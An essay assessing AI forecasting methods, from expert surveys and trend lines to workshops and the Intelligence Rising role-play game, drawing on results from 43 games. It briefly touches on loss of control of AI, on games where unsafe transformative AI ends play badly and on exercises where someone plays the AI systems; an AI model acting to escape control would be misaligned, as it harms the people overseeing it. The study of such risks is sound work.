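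The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of Grace's survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. The institute's experts had come closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Armstrong and Sotala had used famous mathematical problems as their example of something whose timing nobody can predict, because solving them takes insight rather than steady work.

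Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated the pace of AI progress, by Todd's account. "AI 2027" also predicted faster progress than occurred, as the AI Futures Project found when it graded its own forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Expertise evidently helped, contrary to what Armstrong and Sotala's faulty comparison had suggested. Superforecasters may have done worse because they tend to predict little change, which is usually correct in geopolitics.

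Faster progress since 2024 probably explains most of the five misses in one direction, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Todd also picked the questions, and the period is short. The record looks more like one large error that nearly everyone shared, which is the kind of error Avin warned about. His verdict of poor predictive power therefore holds for the speed of AI progress in this period, but it would be too harsh for everything experts forecast, given what they got right about the economy.

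It is less clear whether trend lines did better. In March 2025 Todd published figures for the end of 2026 that assumed the trend would continue. He now judges about three of them on track and three or four too slow. The data allowed two trends, a slower one from before 2024 and a faster one since, and he often chose a figure halfway between them. Progress stayed on the faster line. Anyone who had extended that line would have beaten him and most of the panel, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would last, so choosing it was itself a matter of opinion.

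Todd also misread the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. If progress is steady on that scale, a forecaster who expects another two points each time will soon make predictions that are far too low, even with the right data.

Sarma and colleagues think some trends have predictive value, particularly those in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware. They also note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and say this is stronger evidence because the methods are independent. The methods are probably less independent than they suggest, because the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and choose a model's assumptions all read the same news about AI. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has too few resolved forecasts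 to check how well calibrated any of these methods is.

Old trend lines may now be less useful because AI is speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

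The forecasters had not expected this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's estimate, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

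## Expert panels, workshops and role-play

The interdisciplinary studies Avin describes bring experts together to hear one another's reasons, which a survey doesn't let them do. The experts may meet once, as in the workshop behind the report on malicious use, or repeatedly, as in Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. An economist can then learn from an engineer that a forecast about jobs depends on a machine nobody knows how to build. Deciding what to discuss and whom to invite is hard, because a narrow group overlooks things and a broad one can become unmanageable.

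Avin warns that official syntheses of evidence tend to avoid the questions on which experts are most uncertain or divided, though these may need the most attention. The leading current example of such a review is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with advisers from about 30 countries. This criticism only partly applies to it, because it covers disputed dangers such as losing control of AI and sets out where experts disagree. But it makes no policy recommendations, so governments still have to settle the most contentious questions themselves. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and by that autumn its writers were publishing shorter updates because the research was moving too fast for a yearly report.

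Participatory futures workshops also include people who aren't AI experts but will be affected by AI. Avin's example is a set of British workshops on self-driving cars. He thinks such events could be very valuable if governments support them and both experts and laypeople commit to them, partly because the results would give policy more legitimacy. The workshops take a lot of time, though. The less participants know about AI, the longer it takes to explain it to them, and the more the explanation is likely to influence what they say.

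### The case for role-play

People in a workshop usually explore the future as one team, but in a role-play they take opposing sides, so at least one player has a reason to resist any given plan. Role-players can also propose things the designers never thought of, such as a new kind of treaty, whereas a player of the Superintelligence mod can only choose from actions already in the code.

Avin asks for role-play that is data-driven, realistic, integrative and participatory. Data on computing power or test scores would tie the story to evidence, and realism would rule out the robot uprisings of hobby games such as *Revolt of the Machines*. An integrative exercise could take its timeline from a survey and its effects on jobs from an economist's study. A participatory one would include people whom AI will affect.

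Avin was already running role-plays when he wrote his review, which appeared in January 2019. In July 2017 he took part in a three-person exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". He and his colleagues spent the next two years on unstructured versions. The reprint's opening note says the review "led directly" to Intelligence Rising, but this can only be true of the structured game, which the team designed in September 2019.

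The review doesn't mention these sessions, so when Avin wrote that he knew of no exercises on long-term AI, he may have meant only formal events. A year later, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) wrote in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that nobody had yet used role-play in AI futures studies, citing only Avin's review as evidence. They also describe more than 30 events of their own.

### When role-play suits a problem

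Avin and colleagues list five conditions that suit role-play. Three come from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, the options are unclear or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two, that large changes are likely and that the decision-makers are in conflict, come from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong who studied AI predictions).

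AI development meets all five conditions, but Parson and Armstrong had different aims. Parson's conditions describe problems too complicated for standard methods of decision-making, while Armstrong wanted to know when role-play correctly predicts a decision. Armstrong (2001) also writes in *Role Playing* that the method works best when only a few parties interact, ideally two, a condition that Avin and colleagues leave out.

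His example of too many parties is the mock conventions that Washington and Lee University has held since 1908 to predict presidential nominees. In the 12 contests from 1936 to 1984 that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times. Intelligence Rising has only four main teams, which helps, but the real contest over AI has many more participants.

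### How well it predicts decisions

In one of Armstrong's experiments, groups played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, when regulators wanted to ban its drug Panalba. None of the 83 groups withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. Of 64 people who tried to predict the decision without role-playing, 34% got it right. When Armstrong asked 71 others what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose to fight. People evidently behave differently in a role, and find it hard to predict this without playing the role themselves.

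In two other conflicts, Armstrong gave pairs of people the role descriptions and asked them to discuss the situation from the parties' perspectives before predicting the outcome. Their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who hadn't seen the roles. The benefit of role-play apparently came from dealing with an opponent who responded.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared role-play with predictions by experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. He used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a sit-in by Dutch artists. The role-players, mostly students, read their roles and then a description of the situation, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Game theorists and other participants, who were also mostly students, chose the most likely decision from the same list of possible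 decisions without role-playing. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting*, Green (2004) kept five of the conflicts and added three of types that game theorists prefer, in case the original selection had put them at a disadvantage.

| Method | Correct forecasts, six conflicts (2002) | Correct forecasts, eight conflicts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
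| Role-play | 64% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Judgement without role-play | 28% | 32% |

Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time in the 2002 study. The game theorists' small lead came almost entirely from Panalba. On the five conflicts in which the parties dealt with each other, *Role Play Works* reports 28% for the game theorists and 27% for the students.

Other researchers raised concerns about the study, and Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none threatened his conclusion. Armstrong's commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that the design was biased in favour of game theory. One possible bias is that the game theorists could skip conflicts they found difficult, and nine of the 21 skipped some. But Armstrong was hardly neutral, since 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study came from his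 earlier research.

The choice of conflicts is a bigger problem. Armstrong concedes that researchers may select past cases because the outcomes surprised experts, which would make judgement look less accurate than it is. This may have happened with his own five real cases, where people who judged without role-play were right 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. An American football dispute avoids the problem, because Armstrong's team described it before negotiations had begun. The players went on strike, as 60% of role-play forecasts and 27% of judgement forecasts had predicted.

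That result is encouraging, but it is only one case. Having hundreds of participants doesn't make up for testing only a few conflicts, especially when accuracy varied so much between them. Role-players matched the real decision 82% of the time in the nurses' disputes but only 29% of the time in the artists' sit-ins. Role-play seems to predict how disputes will end better than unaided guessing does, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the averages suggest.

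### From one dispute to a decade of AI

Armstrong and Green tested forecasts of single decisions by known parties, with a short list of possible outcomes. A role-play about AI covers ten years or more, and each decision changes the situation in which players make the next. If a group has a 64% chance of predicting each major decision correctly, its chance of getting five in a row right is about 11%. The real chance would be lower, because nobody can list the options that governments will have in 2035.

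Role-play also reproduces only how people behave. Students can act out a pay dispute because they know roughly how people bargain, but they can't act out a scientific discovery that nobody has made, so the game needs another way to determine whether research succeeds. In Intelligence Rising, that depends on the designers' choices, dice rolls and the facilitator, who runs the game and decides what the players' actions lead to.

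### How a game of Intelligence Rising works

A standard session has four to twelve players and takes about four hours. In the version used from 2020 to 2024, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research capacity among AI projects. They commit to these choices without knowing the other teams' choices, and can keep their own secret afterwards. A company can therefore sign a treaty against risky research and continue the research in private.

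Research in the game follows a technology tree, which shows the advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. The tree leads up to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Whether research succeeds depends on dice rolls. In the 2020 rules, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had put into a project.

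The facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together, using each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power (influence), often with more dice. For example, if China blockades Taiwan, American companies may lose access to chips and global stability may fall. An American presidential election takes place every second turn and also depends partly on dice. The facilitator announces the public results and privately tells teams how their secret actions turned out.

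Play typically continues until someone develops radically transformative AI, and another roll decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy it at once, each must roll, and the game ends badly if any of them fails. For example, if two teams each have an 80% chance of safety, both succeed only 64% of the time. Even players who have agreed to slow down and check one another's systems usually have to make this final roll.

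In the debrief, the facilitator reveals the secrets, and the players discuss how well they served their roles' goals and what surprised them. They can also dispute the facilitator's rulings. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial because a facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge affect the whole game.

### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Their co-author Alexander Saeri asked each of the three to list their lessons separately, then led a session in which they sorted the lessons into themes.

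Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies almost always raced one another when research was public, and the players running them often praised safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. In the preprint of the paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that in "quite a few games" the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team then secretly broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

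Some of these patterns come largely from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and gaining military or cyber power is one way to win. The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and many of the players already worried about AI safety. But a player who stops on the last turn misses the climax of a four-hour game, while a real executive would have lawyers, regulators and a reputation to think about.

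The players' portrayal of China needs similar caution. Those running the Chinese government and company usually planned together, although nobody had told them to, and they tended to take safety seriously. The three facilitators write that over the years they have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. The games are weak evidence for that view, because the players acting as Chinese officials were mostly European and American, and the facilitators themselves observe that many players were less comfortable in those roles.

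The record of the games is also thin. The same three people designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper, and they compared notes along the way. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. It would have helped to follow Armstrong's advice to have several people classify the outcomes independently and to vary the description of the situation between sessions.

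### A fast timetable that proved accurate

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates predicted. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be quicker than the players expected, and a short timetable also kept world politics recognisable. In 2020 they stressed in every debrief that the faster pace was an assumption. They now say it proved more accurate than their estimates, which fits the wider pattern of experts underestimating AI progress.

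The designers built the pace of AI progress into the technology tree before play began, so this isn't a success for role-play as a forecasting method. The same games could have gone ahead with the same races and broken treaties even if real AI progress had stalled in 2021. The result does support exploring futures in which AI progresses faster than one's best guess, but written scenarios can also explore those futures.

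Other inputs have proved less accurate. The designers gave the leading roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and included start-ups only as outside shocks. They acknowledge that by 2024 start-ups were producing the best AI systems.

### Does playing change how people think?

The facilitators saw large changes in players' beliefs, but they were relying on impressions formed during and just after the games. They left a more rigorous assessment, with surveys and interviews, to a separate study by Lara Mani and colleagues. CSER also describes surveys of players before and after each exercise.

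One stated purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible. Asking players whether they find it more plausible afterwards would show whether the game had persuaded them, but not whether they were considering a wider range of futures, which was Avin's original aim. A better test would be to have players assign probabilities to several futures before and after the game, and compare their answers with those of people who had spent the same four hours reading scenarios.

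People may ignore the results of a role-play even when they are accurate. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out their competitors' behaviour in a new market. The results were so different from what the executives expected that they ignored them. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had harmed the company.

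Getting powerful people to play is difficult too. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said he would like to run the game for members of the Trump administration. It takes four to five hours, or about three when abridged, and he said attempts at a shorter version hadn't worked. Few senior officials can spare that much time, so their advisers are more likely to attend.

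Other groups now run similar exercises. The AI Futures Project held about 25 while preparing "AI 2027". In its games someone plays the AI systems, whereas Intelligence Rising mostly uses dice to determine whether they are safe. Using role-play to develop a written scenario is close to the integration Avin wanted. But the designers and players of these games probably share many ideas about AI, so a race in both games is weak confirmation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like teams in other parts of the world to build their own games and compare the results. If players in Beijing or Nairobi also raced under rules written by a different team, that would be much better evidence.
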